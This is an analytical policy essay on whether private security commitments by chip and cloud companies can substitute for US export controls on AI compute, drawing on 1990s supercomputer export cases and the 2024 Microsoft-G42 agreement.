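# Can Private Security Commitments by AI Companies Replace Government Export Controls on Compute?

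## How chip export controls work and what a company's promise could replace

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to the advanced chips used to train and run large AI models, with China as the main target. Companies in the chip trade offer their own safeguards, such as contracts that forbid resale, buyer identity checks, tracking software and audits. Some people argue that these safeguards could partly or fully replace government licenses.

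The controls are meant to ration compute, the processing power that large numbers of advanced chips supply. Anyone can copy an algorithm, but chips are expensive physical goods that can be counted, and a few American designers lead the market, as *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on using 5G networks against chip smuggling, points out. The government wants to limit the compute that companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier AI, whether for military or civilian use, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the newest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

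### What BIS does

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. It controls chips above a performance threshold, and exporters of those chips have to consider where they are going, who will receive them and how the recipient will use them. A shipment to China or another arms-embargoed country (Country Group D:5 in the rules) needs an export license, which permits a particular export and may carry conditions. BIS restated in May guidance that exporters also need a license for a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries, so a shipment to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Dubai needs one too (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that it considers a risk and to which exports need a special license.

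In November 2026 BIS extended the license requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. It did so to prevent diversion, which occurs when chips, or access to them, go to a person, place or use that the government has not authorized.

A license requirement restricts trade without banning it, and how much trade gets through depends on the policy the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to review applications. That policy can change quickly. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes as the company's second-best AI chip. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*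 (2026) moved H200-class chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a license but had a much better chance of getting one.

### How a chip reaches its user

A chip designer such as Nvidia pays a foundry to manufacture its chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three routes from there to the customer. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others buy finished servers from a builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. The third route runs through distributors. The few large distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics) rarely deal with the end customer. They supply resellers around the world, many of them small firms.

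The server goes into a data center. The owner may run its own AI models there, or may be a cloud company that rents out the chips. Some cloud companies are neoclouds, newer firms whose main business is renting out AI chips. Cloud customers may use the chips remotely from another country.

The original seller knows less with each resale, and US law makes some allowance for this. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. BIS interprets "knowledge" broadly. An exporter must ask questions when a deal shows a warning sign, or "red flag", and may not deliberately avoid learning the facts. Foreign resellers are also liable, because the chips remain under US jurisdiction wherever they are sold. But Avellar and Grunewald caution that tracing chips through a foreign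 company's records may be impractical without formal cooperation from the government there.

BIS also lacks a clear view of where chips are after export. Its license applications and export filings give a total of past shipments, but they do not show which chips are in a given building today. The general record-keeping rules do not require companies to keep inventory logs that would show this.

### Smuggled chips, rented chips and stolen models

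The most familiar danger is smuggling. In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with shipping Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years. On October 1, 2026, authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server company. According to the indictment, servers worth over $300 million took a similar route, with false paperwork about who would use them. *5G CATS* covers both cases and notes that investigators reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) attributes this weakness to the design of the controls. They assume that someone can verify who is using a chip and for what after it is sold, and can detect its passage through third countries, but they provide no way to do either.

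A chip can also serve a prohibited user without leaving its declared location, because a cloud customer needs only a network connection. For years, export rules largely did not cover this kind of remote access. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed that view in 2014. Under that interpretation, a Chinese company that could not import a server could rent the same server abroad.

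A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrowed the remote-access gap. Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes this as aligning remote access with the controls on physical shipment. The new requirement does not apply below the "significant" threshold, and much still depends on how carefully cloud companies vet their customers.

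A trained AI model can also be stolen. Its weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and whoever copies them has the model without paying for the compute that produced it. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, which four researchers wrote after visiting the country in late 2024, warns that hosting weights abroad raises the risk of theft, particularly where a data center's security is poor. The researchers also doubt that ordinary commercial security, in the Emirates or the United States, will keep out state-sponsored attackers as AI grows more capable.

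Export law has done little to protect model weights in foreign data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule issued in January 2025, added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it deleted the classification for weights. Protection therefore depends largely on whatever security conditions BIS attaches to the chips and on what the companies choose to do.

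A safeguard against one of these dangers may be useless against another. For instance, tracking software can show that a chip has never left Abu Dhabi even if a prohibited customer is renting it remotely.

### Three meanings of "substitute"

A private security commitment is a safeguard that a company promises in its own policy or in a contract, whether or not a government also requires it. The claim that such commitments can substitute for export controls can mean at least three things, and people switch between them.

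- **The commitment replaces the license.** The exporter ships without asking BIS, and the company's promise is the only safeguard on the sale.
- **The commitment is a condition of the license.** The company does the work, but because the government requires it. The H200 rule of January 2026 is a clear example. An exporter must certify that the Chinese recipient will screen its own customers to keep out unauthorized remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave. BIS can still refuse the application.
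- **The commitment adds protection beside the license.** The company does more than the law asks, and the license requirement stays as it was. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* encourages this: an effective compliance program should ordinarily count in a company's favor when BIS sets a civil penalty.

Arrangements can fall between government licensing and a company's voluntary promise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) lets the bureau approve a data center in advance, after which exporters may ship to it without a separate license for each sale. The approved operator must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The export regulations impose these duties, so the operator can be penalized for violating them.

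The difference between a license condition and a voluntary promise matters most when judging a company's record. Suppose a cloud company strips out Chinese equipment and screens every customer because its license depends on doing so. Its good record shows that the condition worked, but not that the company would have done the same with no license at stake. Anyone who wants to abolish the license needs evidence that it would.

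### What governments can do and companies cannot

A government's clearest advantage is that it can punish violators. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, a person who willfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Conviction also brings forfeiture of the goods and the proceeds. Without a criminal case, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still impose a civil fine for each violation, revoke licenses and ban the violator from exporting. The BIS *Penalties* page puts the maximum civil fine at $374,474 (as of January 2025, rising with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

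BIS can also subpoena witnesses and records, search and seize goods, make arrests, run undercover operations, and check buyers before and after a shipment. A company that suspects its distributor's customer can ask to inspect the customer's warehouse, but it can't get a warrant if the customer refuses.

Export law also binds people who have no agreement with the chipmaker, which is perhaps more important for a product that changes hands so often. A contract generally binds only the parties who signed it. If Nvidia forbids a distributor to sell to China, a reseller two steps down the chain has made Nvidia no promise. The statute forbids anyone to buy, sell, store, finance, service or use a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. When BIS denies a firm its export privileges, other businesses also break the law if they take part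 in export transactions with that firm.

Companies have other advantages, including their order histories and correspondence with customers. A cloud provider can see which accounts use its machines and how heavily. A chipmaker writes software for its chips and can build in checks on their location. BIS may subpoena a company's records, but it first has to suspect that they contain something relevant.

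Chip suppliers also control the additional chips, repairs and software updates that customers will want later, and can withhold them on suspicion alone. BIS can issue emergency orders to prevent imminent violations, but it must give notice and the chance of a hearing before it imposes an ordinary civil penalty. But a supplier such as Nvidia loses revenue from each customer it cuts off, and a competitor may take the order.

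### When a promise deters

A simple test, familiar from the economics of law enforcement, helps to judge whether a promise is credible. It deters diversion when

**p × L > G**

where p is the chance of detection, L is the loss if caught and G is the gain from the diversion. Put the other way round, the loss has to be larger than G divided by p.

In a hypothetical example, a reseller buys a server for $300,000 and sells it to a forbidden buyer for $450,000, gaining $150,000. If the chance of detection is 10%, the loss from being caught must exceed $1.5 million ($150,000 ÷ 0.10) to make such sales unprofitable on average. If the chance is 1%, the loss must exceed $15 million.

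The maximum civil fine on that sale, at twice its value, would be $900,000. With a 10% chance of detection, that fine alone would not deter the reseller; the chance would have to be above one in six. The same problem applies to larger deals, because the maximum fine rises only in proportion to the sale. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over exports of chipmaking tools to China. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) reports that this sum reflects the statutory maximum, which implies sales of roughly $126 million. Whether such a fine deters the next exporter depends on the profit margin and on how often BIS catches violators. David Peters, BIS's head of enforcement, has called the present maximum insufficient, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. Where the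 fine is too small to deter, prison, forfeiture and a ban on exporting have to make up the difference.

The main penalty a company could impose in place of legal ones is the loss of future business. That may well hurt a neocloud that expects to buy chips for years more than a fine would. It would not deter a shell company set up to handle a single shipment, which is what a smuggler will use. Private penalties work best on the customers with the most to lose, who are probably not the ones to worry about most. Criminal law can at least pursue the people behind the shell company, though the United States may need another government to hand them over if they live abroad.

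The companies' records and access to the hardware, however, matter a great deal for the chance of detection. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a method smugglers can sometimes evade is still useful if it makes evasion more expensive. In the test, such a method raises p or reduces G.

Nobody knows p, because prosecutors can count the shipments they caught but not the ones they missed. The test also applies to the company making the promise, not only to its customers. A chipmaker that promises to screen buyers still profits each time it lets a doubtful order through. Its promise is credible only if outsiders have a fair chance of finding out, and if the company would lose more from being found out than it gained from the sale.

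### Who wants what

Much of the chip industry wants fewer license requirements, and the White House has often been reluctant to add new ones. In practice, opposing license rules leaves more to company promises, though opponents don't necessarily trust those promises. Some foreign-policy analysts also worry that overprotective controls may drive Gulf states toward America's adversaries, a concern that The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* (2024) raises. Avellar and Grunewald take a middle position, in which private firms do much of the checking alongside a BIS that is short of money. Members of both parties in Congress want tighter controls, as do advocates of stricter enforcement. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reported in April that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a set of bipartisan bills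 to close what its members see as loopholes, and that the White House and industry were likely to object. At a briefing that FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026) summarizes, speakers complained that civil penalties often amount to a cost of doing business and that insiders have too little incentive to report violations.

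## Supercomputer sales in the 1990s, when exporters judged their own customers

In 1996, the United States began letting computer makers decide for themselves whether selling a wide range of supercomputers to a foreign buyer required an export license. Weather services wanted supercomputers for forecasting, as did weapons laboratories for simulating nuclear explosions. Before 1996, a license to sell one to a country such as India could come with a detailed security plan. Private companies did most of the daily work under both arrangements, so comparing them helps to show what the license added.

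### Security plans, and the Cray sold to India

India wanted a supercomputer from the American maker Cray to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported that in December 1986, after a year of deadlock, the two governments tentatively agreed on safeguards for a $15 million sale. India had asked for the two-processor XMP-24, which Washington considered too advanced to release. India settled for a lesser system in October 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The next month, a minister told India's upper house that the smaller XMP-14 met the country's needs (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A*, 1987). The license requirement had limited what India could buy before any safeguards applied. A promise from Cray would probably not have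 done that, since Cray stood to gain from selling the bigger machine.

*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the computer went to a weather forecasting center in New Delhi, under strict conditions and direct US security until 1994. As evidence that the safeguards worked, Cray officials later pointed to Indian press articles complaining of "American highhandedness" because Indian aeronautical engineers could not get access to the machine, according to *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), a page on a Cray history website. Cray was defending its own sale, and a refused request doesn't show what the authorized users ran, but the articles are still some evidence because the Indian press had no reason to flatter Cray.

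*Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (renamed BIS in 2002), lists 36 safeguards that such plans could require. It was published after the Indian sale, and officials chose from the list for each license. The buyer signed the plan and the buyer's government certified it. The plan could require security staff to guard the computer around the clock, read the usage logs every day and stop any suspicious run to inspect its output. The seller's representatives had to be present when staff created accounts or assigned passwords. Nobody could run a program at full scale until the security staff and the seller had certified that it served the approved purpose. The plan could also require a quarterly audit by a consultant whom both governments had approved and the buyer paid. If the buyer broke the terms, the US government could suspend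 the license and refuse further licenses for spare parts.

This was far stricter on paper than anything a cloud company does for an ordinary customer, but the US government did little to check it. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined the system in 1998, Commerce Department officials said they no longer reviewed computer logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), they regarded monitoring the plans as ultimately the exporter's responsibility, so even under a license the government relied on the seller to report its own customer.

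### The change of January 1996

The Clinton administration rewrote the rules in January 1996. It rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS); a good personal computer of 1998 scored about 400. It sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Sales to Western Europe and Japan needed no license, while countries such as Iran and North Korea remained under a virtual embargo. The important change for this question concerned tier 3, which covered 50 countries, including Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel.

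| Computer's speed | Civilian buyer in tier 3 | Military or weapons-related buyer in tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 MTOPS | Generally no license | Generally no license |
| 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS | No license | License |
| Above 7,000 MTOPS | License | License |

In the middle row, whether a sale needed a license depended on whether the buyer was civilian or military, and the exporter made that judgment. Commerce published a list of warning signs and urged companies to call when in doubt. But GAO found that some officials in industry and government thought companies lacked the information to tell civilian from military buyers in some of these countries, particularly China. Some of that information was available only to the US government.

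Commerce approved 395 licenses for such computers in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997. Exports rose from 301 machines to 3,330 over the same period, though the two counts use slightly different speed cutoffs. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies sent 77 of these computers to China and 19 to India, all without individual licenses.

The rule change also ended the security plans for machines below the new limit. The Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, describes one result in *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*. A government panel had opposed a sale to an Israeli site because US personnel could not enter it, but after the rule change the sale could go ahead.

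### Two Russian weapons laboratories

On January 13, 1997, Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, announced at a press conference that his ministry had acquired five American supercomputers for simulating nuclear explosions. The Arms Control Association reported that he listed four Silicon Graphics servers and one IBM system.

The Silicon Graphics machines had gone to Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory in the Urals. According to the charging letter from the Bureau of Export Administration (2001), the company shipped them in September 1996 under the new no-license rule and sent memory upgrades in January 1997. Silicon Graphics (1997) explained that it had concluded it needed no license because the laboratory had said it would model water pollution and the atmosphere and study the safety of nuclear power plants. Its chief executive, Edward McCracken, admitted "errors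 in judgment" in "not asking the right questions prior to the sale". The laboratory's stated use should not have mattered much, because the no-license rule excluded sales to nuclear weapons organizations as well as sales for weapons work.

Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felony charges in 2003, more than six years after the sale. It paid a $1 million criminal fine and $182,000 in civil penalties, and the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended a three-year ban on its exports to Russia. The civil settlement also covered alleged illegal exports to Israel's defense ministry.

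IBM's Moscow subsidiary behaved worse. It began negotiating in 1995 with agents of Arzamas-16, another weapons laboratory, and knew what the laboratory did. IBM applied in February 1996 for permission to sell it one computer. Germany, from which IBM meant to ship, refused in May, and the Commerce Department declined in October. By then the subsidiary had arranged a different sale through a Russian intermediary. USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), which reproduces the Justice Department's statement, gives the sequence:

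1. In September 1996 the subsidiary sold the intermediary 16 computers and related equipment for about $1.5 million, knowing that they were for Arzamas-16.
2. They traveled from an IBM facility in Europe to a freight forwarder in the Netherlands, and by truck to the laboratory in early October.
3. In November an employee of the subsidiary helped to install them, and the intermediary ordered a seventeenth computer for about $600,000.
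4. That computer left the Netherlands in February 1997, a month after Mikhailov's press conference.

Miller (1998), *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales*, reported from court papers that the subsidiary had told IBM headquarters the machines were for oil field research. Prosecutors said the parent company had done nothing wrong. This means that a large company's central compliance office could not rely on what its own sales office told it.

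On July 31, 1998, the subsidiary pleaded guilty and received the maximum criminal fine, $8.5 million. The Bureau of Export Administration's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998) also reports the maximum civil fine, $171,000, and a suspended two-year export ban. The sales had brought in $2.1 million. Even if all of it was profit, penalties of this size would deter a similar sale if the chance of detection were above about 24%. But luck played a large part in the detection here, since the buyer's own minister announced the purchase.

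Four years later, the middlemen received much smaller fines. *Fines Assessed for Illegal Transshipment of Computers to Russia* (2002) reports penalties of $40,000 for a Texas company and $20,000 for a Russian citizen. Russia refused to return the computers, and the US Energy Department did not announce until September 1999 that 16 of them had moved from the weapons laboratory to a civilian computing center, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*.

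The Silicon Graphics case is stronger evidence against self-screening than the IBM case. Silicon Graphics accepted what a weapons laboratory said about itself, and under the rule no official had a chance to object before shipment. IBM's subsidiary evaded a license requirement it knew about, which a dishonest seller can do under any system. When IBM did ask permission, two governments refused.

### Congress asks for notice and inspections

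Congress partly reversed the policy in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, which President Clinton signed on November 18, 1997. An exporter now had to notify Commerce before shipping a computer of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998), Commerce passed each notice within 24 hours to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any of them objected in writing within 10 days, the notice became a license application. Commerce also had to verify every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it reached a tier 3 country.

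The White House had warned of a "bureaucratic logjam". The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* replied that companies were exporting only about two affected computers a week. But Commerce reviewed 938 notices between February 1998 and March 1999, or about 16 a week. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that the agencies let 828 sales proceed and required license applications for 101; the other nine notices were incomplete. Of the 101 applications, Commerce approved 16, with conditions, and denied 6. It returned 79 without action, which in effect blocked those sales, though some exporters substituted slower machines that needed no license.

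These figures are probably the best available measure of how well exporters judged their customers. A company that knew its buyer was military had to apply for a license directly, so the notices covered only buyers that the exporters took to be civilian. The agencies objected to 11% of the notices, but not every objection meant that the exporter had misjudged its buyer. Many of the 21 objections over India followed from sanctions after its nuclear tests of May 1998, and a few objections concerned human rights. Most of the objections, however, rested on suspected military or weapons-related activity. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency alone objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications buyers, which it believed had close ties to the military.

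Nine objections concerned buyers that had already received American supercomputers without a license. Commerce replied that these were only 2.61% of the earlier unlicensed exports. However, the review could flag an earlier buyer only if it tried to buy another machine.

In the first year, Commerce completed inspections of only 104 of the 390 computers, and of only 1 of the 191 in China. Chinese authorities would not allow visits to machines shipped before a June 1998 arrangement, and many later shipments lacked the Chinese certificate that the arrangement required. Commerce reported that all 104 inspections were favorable, but an unfinished one showed that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

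Inspectors could confirm that a computer was in the right building, but Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO that a user could easily conceal what it was running. Finding out would have required experts to examine the machine's internal data, at considerable cost. Inspectors of AI data centers face a similar problem today.

Silicon Graphics also had trouble with the new requirements. The Bureau of Export Administration charged it with sending computers to China and the United Arab Emirates in October 1998, and to Qatar in February 2000, without the required notice or a license. By then the company had been under investigation for the Russian sale for more than a year.

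### The case for letting go

The administration left these judgments to exporters partly because it thought computers this powerful were becoming impossible to control, whatever the law required. A 1995 Stanford University study, which the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned, concluded that American machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already widely available around the world, and that machines of 7,000 would be by 1997. Makers were building powerful computers out of ordinary processors. Users could add processors without the seller's help, or link many small machines together. Resellers handled more of the sales, and after about two years, as owners replaced their machines, the original seller might no longer know where the old ones went. The study argued that unworkable controls would burden the industry and discredit effective ones.

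GAO found no data or analysis in the study to support the claim that the machines were uncontrollable, and no estimate of what control would cost. The study also did not assess how countries of concern would use the computers for weapons, although that was part of its assignment. Foreign competition was limited. American companies dominated sales abroad, and Japan and Germany had similar export controls. US makers reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in tier 3 countries, according to a summary of GAO's *Export Controls* testimony.

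In a press story that Nuri (1998) reposted to a mailing list, the study's main author, Seymour Goodman, answered that his team had "a lot of empirical evidence" about the availability of American-built systems. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, argued in the same story that even with American dominance of the market, the government could not realistically keep control of systems below a certain level of performance.

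The two sides were partly answering different questions. GAO asked whether Russia could buy an equivalent machine from someone else, and mostly it could not. Goodman and Reinsch asked whether Washington could keep track of American machines once thousands were in use abroad. Both sides may have been right, but Goodman and Reinsch's point supports raising the performance limit more than letting sellers judge buyers. There is no need to screen buyers of a computer that can't be controlled, and a seller screening buyers of one worth controlling needs information that only the government has.

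The government eventually raised the limits far enough to make much of the screening unnecessary. A rule in the Federal Register (2000) raised the limit for license-free sales to tier 3 countries to 28,000 MTOPS and stopped distinguishing between civilian and military buyers below that limit. The advance notices ended in March 2001, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, though exporters still needed a license if they knew a computer would be used for nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work.

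### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

The lesson that applies best to AI chips is that sellers may not know who ends up with their products. One computer maker told GAO that its foreign customers resold machines to buyers it did not know, and another recorded the purpose of several sales as "resale". Chipmakers that sell through distributors now have the same problem. American companies also lead the market for AI chips, as they did for supercomputers, so the claim that a foreign rival will fill the order needs evidence now, as it did then.

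Today's rules are easier for exporters to apply in one respect. They cover both civilian and military buyers in China, so the seller mainly has to establish where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Shell companies can hide that, but it is usually easier to find out than a telecommunications firm's ties to the army.

The argument from wide availability is harder to apply to AI. An Energy Department study found that personal computers were adequate for rudimentary nuclear weapons, and that the value of faster machines depended heavily on test data. Some weapons work therefore needed only a certain level of computing, which ordinary machines eventually reached. Frontier AI developers, however, compete to have more compute than their rivals, so an older chip loses some of its strategic value as it becomes common. It keeps some value because a developer can link many weaker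 chips together, as the Stanford study predicted for computers.

The old methods are poorly suited to large sales volumes. American companies exported 3,967 of these supercomputers in the 21 months after the 1996 change, and Commerce later struggled to inspect a few hundred. The Stanford study estimated that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 units and several thousand, and AI chips sell in far larger quantities. A security plan that places the seller's staff beside the machine might still work for a few very large data centers, but not for thousands of small resale orders. It also would not work for a cloud business, because all of its customers connect from outside, and the old plans generally forbade outside connections.

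## The Microsoft-G42 agreement of 2024

In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an artificial intelligence company in Abu Dhabi with a history of Chinese partnerships. The two companies also signed a security agreement meant to reassure the US government. Like the supercomputer security plans of the 1990s, the agreement set rules on who could use American machines and for what. Unlike in the 1990s, most users would connect remotely, and the US government was not a party, so Microsoft would have to enforce the rules on its own business partner.

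### G42 and its Chinese ties

G42 (Group 42) builds data centers, rents out cloud computing and developed Jais, an Arabic language model. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president. Its owners include the ruling family, the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to *US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal* (Alper and Bing, 2024). Because of these close ties, the Emirati state could direct G42 to keep or break its promises.

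In January 2024, Representative Mike Gallagher, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List. He wrote that G42 had active relationships with the telecom equipment maker Huawei and the genetics company BGI, both of which the United States had already restricted, and warned that Huawei could undermine the export controls through the hardware and cloud services of a partner like G42. G42 "categorically" denied any connection to the Chinese government or its military industry, according to a Bloomberg story that the trade journal AJOT carried.

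Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* summarizes a more specific allegation, which the Financial Times reported in October 2025, citing unnamed sources. US agencies reportedly obtained intelligence in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped extend the range of Chinese air-to-air missiles. It was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the transfer may not have broken any law. If the report is right, a contract that only required G42 to obey export law might not have prevented the transfer.

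Before G42 signed anything with Microsoft, it promised the US government that it would reduce its ties to China. Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024) reports that G42 reached an understanding with BIS in 2023 that it would cut back its presence in China or face possible punishment. In October of that year, the Commerce Department put the UAE on a list of countries with tighter controls on advanced chips. A G42 representative told CSIS's researchers that in November the company sold its stakes in three Chinese technology firms, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Fortune (2023) quoted G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, as telling the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides."

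Gallagher welcomed G42's sale of its Chinese holdings, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). But Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the holdings had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi company overseen by G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon. CSIS researchers thought this looked more like a reorganization than a divestment. G42 could truthfully report that it had sold the holdings even though Tahnoon still oversaw them.

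### What Microsoft and G42 exchanged

For its $1.5 billion, Microsoft received a minority stake in G42 and a board seat for its president, Brad Smith. According to Microsoft's announcement, G42 also committed to moving its data platform and other important systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The companies planned to sell AI and cloud services together in the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa. Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) pointed out that much of the money would return to Microsoft as G42 paid its Azure bills.

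G42 gained access to AI computing in Microsoft's Emirati data center and permission to sell Microsoft services that ran on it. It also agreed to stop using Huawei equipment, according to The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*. A G42 representative told CSIS researchers that the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though another admitted that much of it had already lost considerable value. Microsoft officials told the researchers that Microsoft staff had watched workers remove Huawei machines. The removal was expensive and hard to fake entirely, although the dollar figure comes from G42 itself.

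On the day of the announcement, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo stressed that the agreement did not authorize any transfer of chips or AI models. A month later, Smith told Reuters about a possible second phase that would include transfers of both (*Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*). He gave no timetable and acknowledged that exports would need the Commerce Department's approval.

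It was never quite clear how far the US government stood behind the contract. Raimondo had traveled to the UAE twice to discuss security for this and other partnerships, and said that officials had been "extensively briefed." Yet *Commerce-backed deal with Emirati AI giant sets off alarm bells in Congress* (2024) cites a Republican congressional staffer who told Politico that the Commerce Department was describing the deal as purely commercial while Microsoft called it Raimondo's brainchild. A senior administration official told Politico that the White House "does not vet the contractual terms" of particular deals. Smith told Reuters that the arrangements for Raimondo's approval were "informal," but that one could tell whether she approved. Such an understanding could easily disappear when a new secretary took office.

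### The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement

The companies called their security contract the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The name is misleading because no government signed it. Microsoft (2025) describes it as a binding framework between two private companies, developed in close consultation with the US and Emirati governments. Reuters reported that the contract requires each company to give security assurances to its home government. Microsoft would therefore give its assurances to the US government, and G42 would give its assurances to the Emirati government. When the companies signed, the two countries had no direct agreement on transfers of sensitive technology.

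Neither company has published the text of the agreement. The table separates what Microsoft wrote in its April 2024 and November 2025 announcements from terms reported only by the press.

| Subject | Microsoft's two announcements | Terms in press reports | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer vetting | Meet or exceed US standards for Know Your Customer checks | G42 must determine who is using Microsoft's technology and keep Chinese firms from training AI models with it | Reuters |
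| Data and physical security | Meet or exceed US standards | Microsoft was considering locked areas inside data centers | Reuters |
| Trade law | Comply with US and international trade law | G42 must comply with US rules as they change | Reuters |
| Use and sharing | Follow responsible AI practices | No use for surveillance; G42 must get permission before sharing technology with other governments or militaries | The New York Times |
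| Chinese equipment | Not mentioned | G42 stops using Huawei telecom equipment | The New York Times |
| Audits | Compliance systems follow industry auditing standards | Microsoft may audit how G42 uses its technology | The New York Times |
| Penalties | Not mentioned | Microsoft may impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London | Reuters |

The published duties are so broad that an outsider would struggle to identify a breach. One is to "meet or exceed" US standards for customer checks, but in the spring of 2024 regulators had only proposed a customer-screening rule for cloud companies. The reported terms are more useful because they forbid particular acts, but the public has to rely on people involved in the deal, chiefly Microsoft's executives, for information about most of them.

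The companies have not disclosed how large the penalties are, which violations trigger them, or how long the duties last. It is also unclear whether a US agency can demand an audit or see the results. Some terms may not have been settled by May 2024, when Smith told Reuters that many details remained to be worked out, including how to protect model weights, the part of the technology that is easiest to copy.

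### What would happen after a breach

Suppose that a Chinese company sets up a shell firm in Dubai, rents computing power from G42 and trains an AI model with it. The contract forbids this, but someone has to notice the violation, and G42 is probably the first that could. According to Semafor, its data centers record activity closely enough to reveal changes in computing that might mean a customer is training a very large model. G42 would then have to report its own failure to Microsoft, its investor.

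Microsoft might find out about the shell firm through an audit or from activity on machines it runs. Outside auditors could help, but when a firm checked in 2024 whether G42 was getting rid of Chinese equipment, G42 had chosen and paid that firm. Some US officials worried that the large fee created a conflict of interest, according to a Bloomberg article that TechCentral republished. American intelligence agencies might learn of the shell firm on their own, but they may be unwilling to reveal their evidence to a private company or an arbitrator.

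Once Microsoft learned of a breach, it could impose a financial penalty. If G42 refused to pay, Microsoft could seek arbitration in London. Arbitration is a private alternative to a lawsuit, in which both sides agree in advance to accept the arbitrators' decision. Courts in most countries will enforce such decisions under a 1958 treaty. Microsoft told Reuters that it therefore would not need to rely on the UAE's legal system and could seize G42's assets in many countries.

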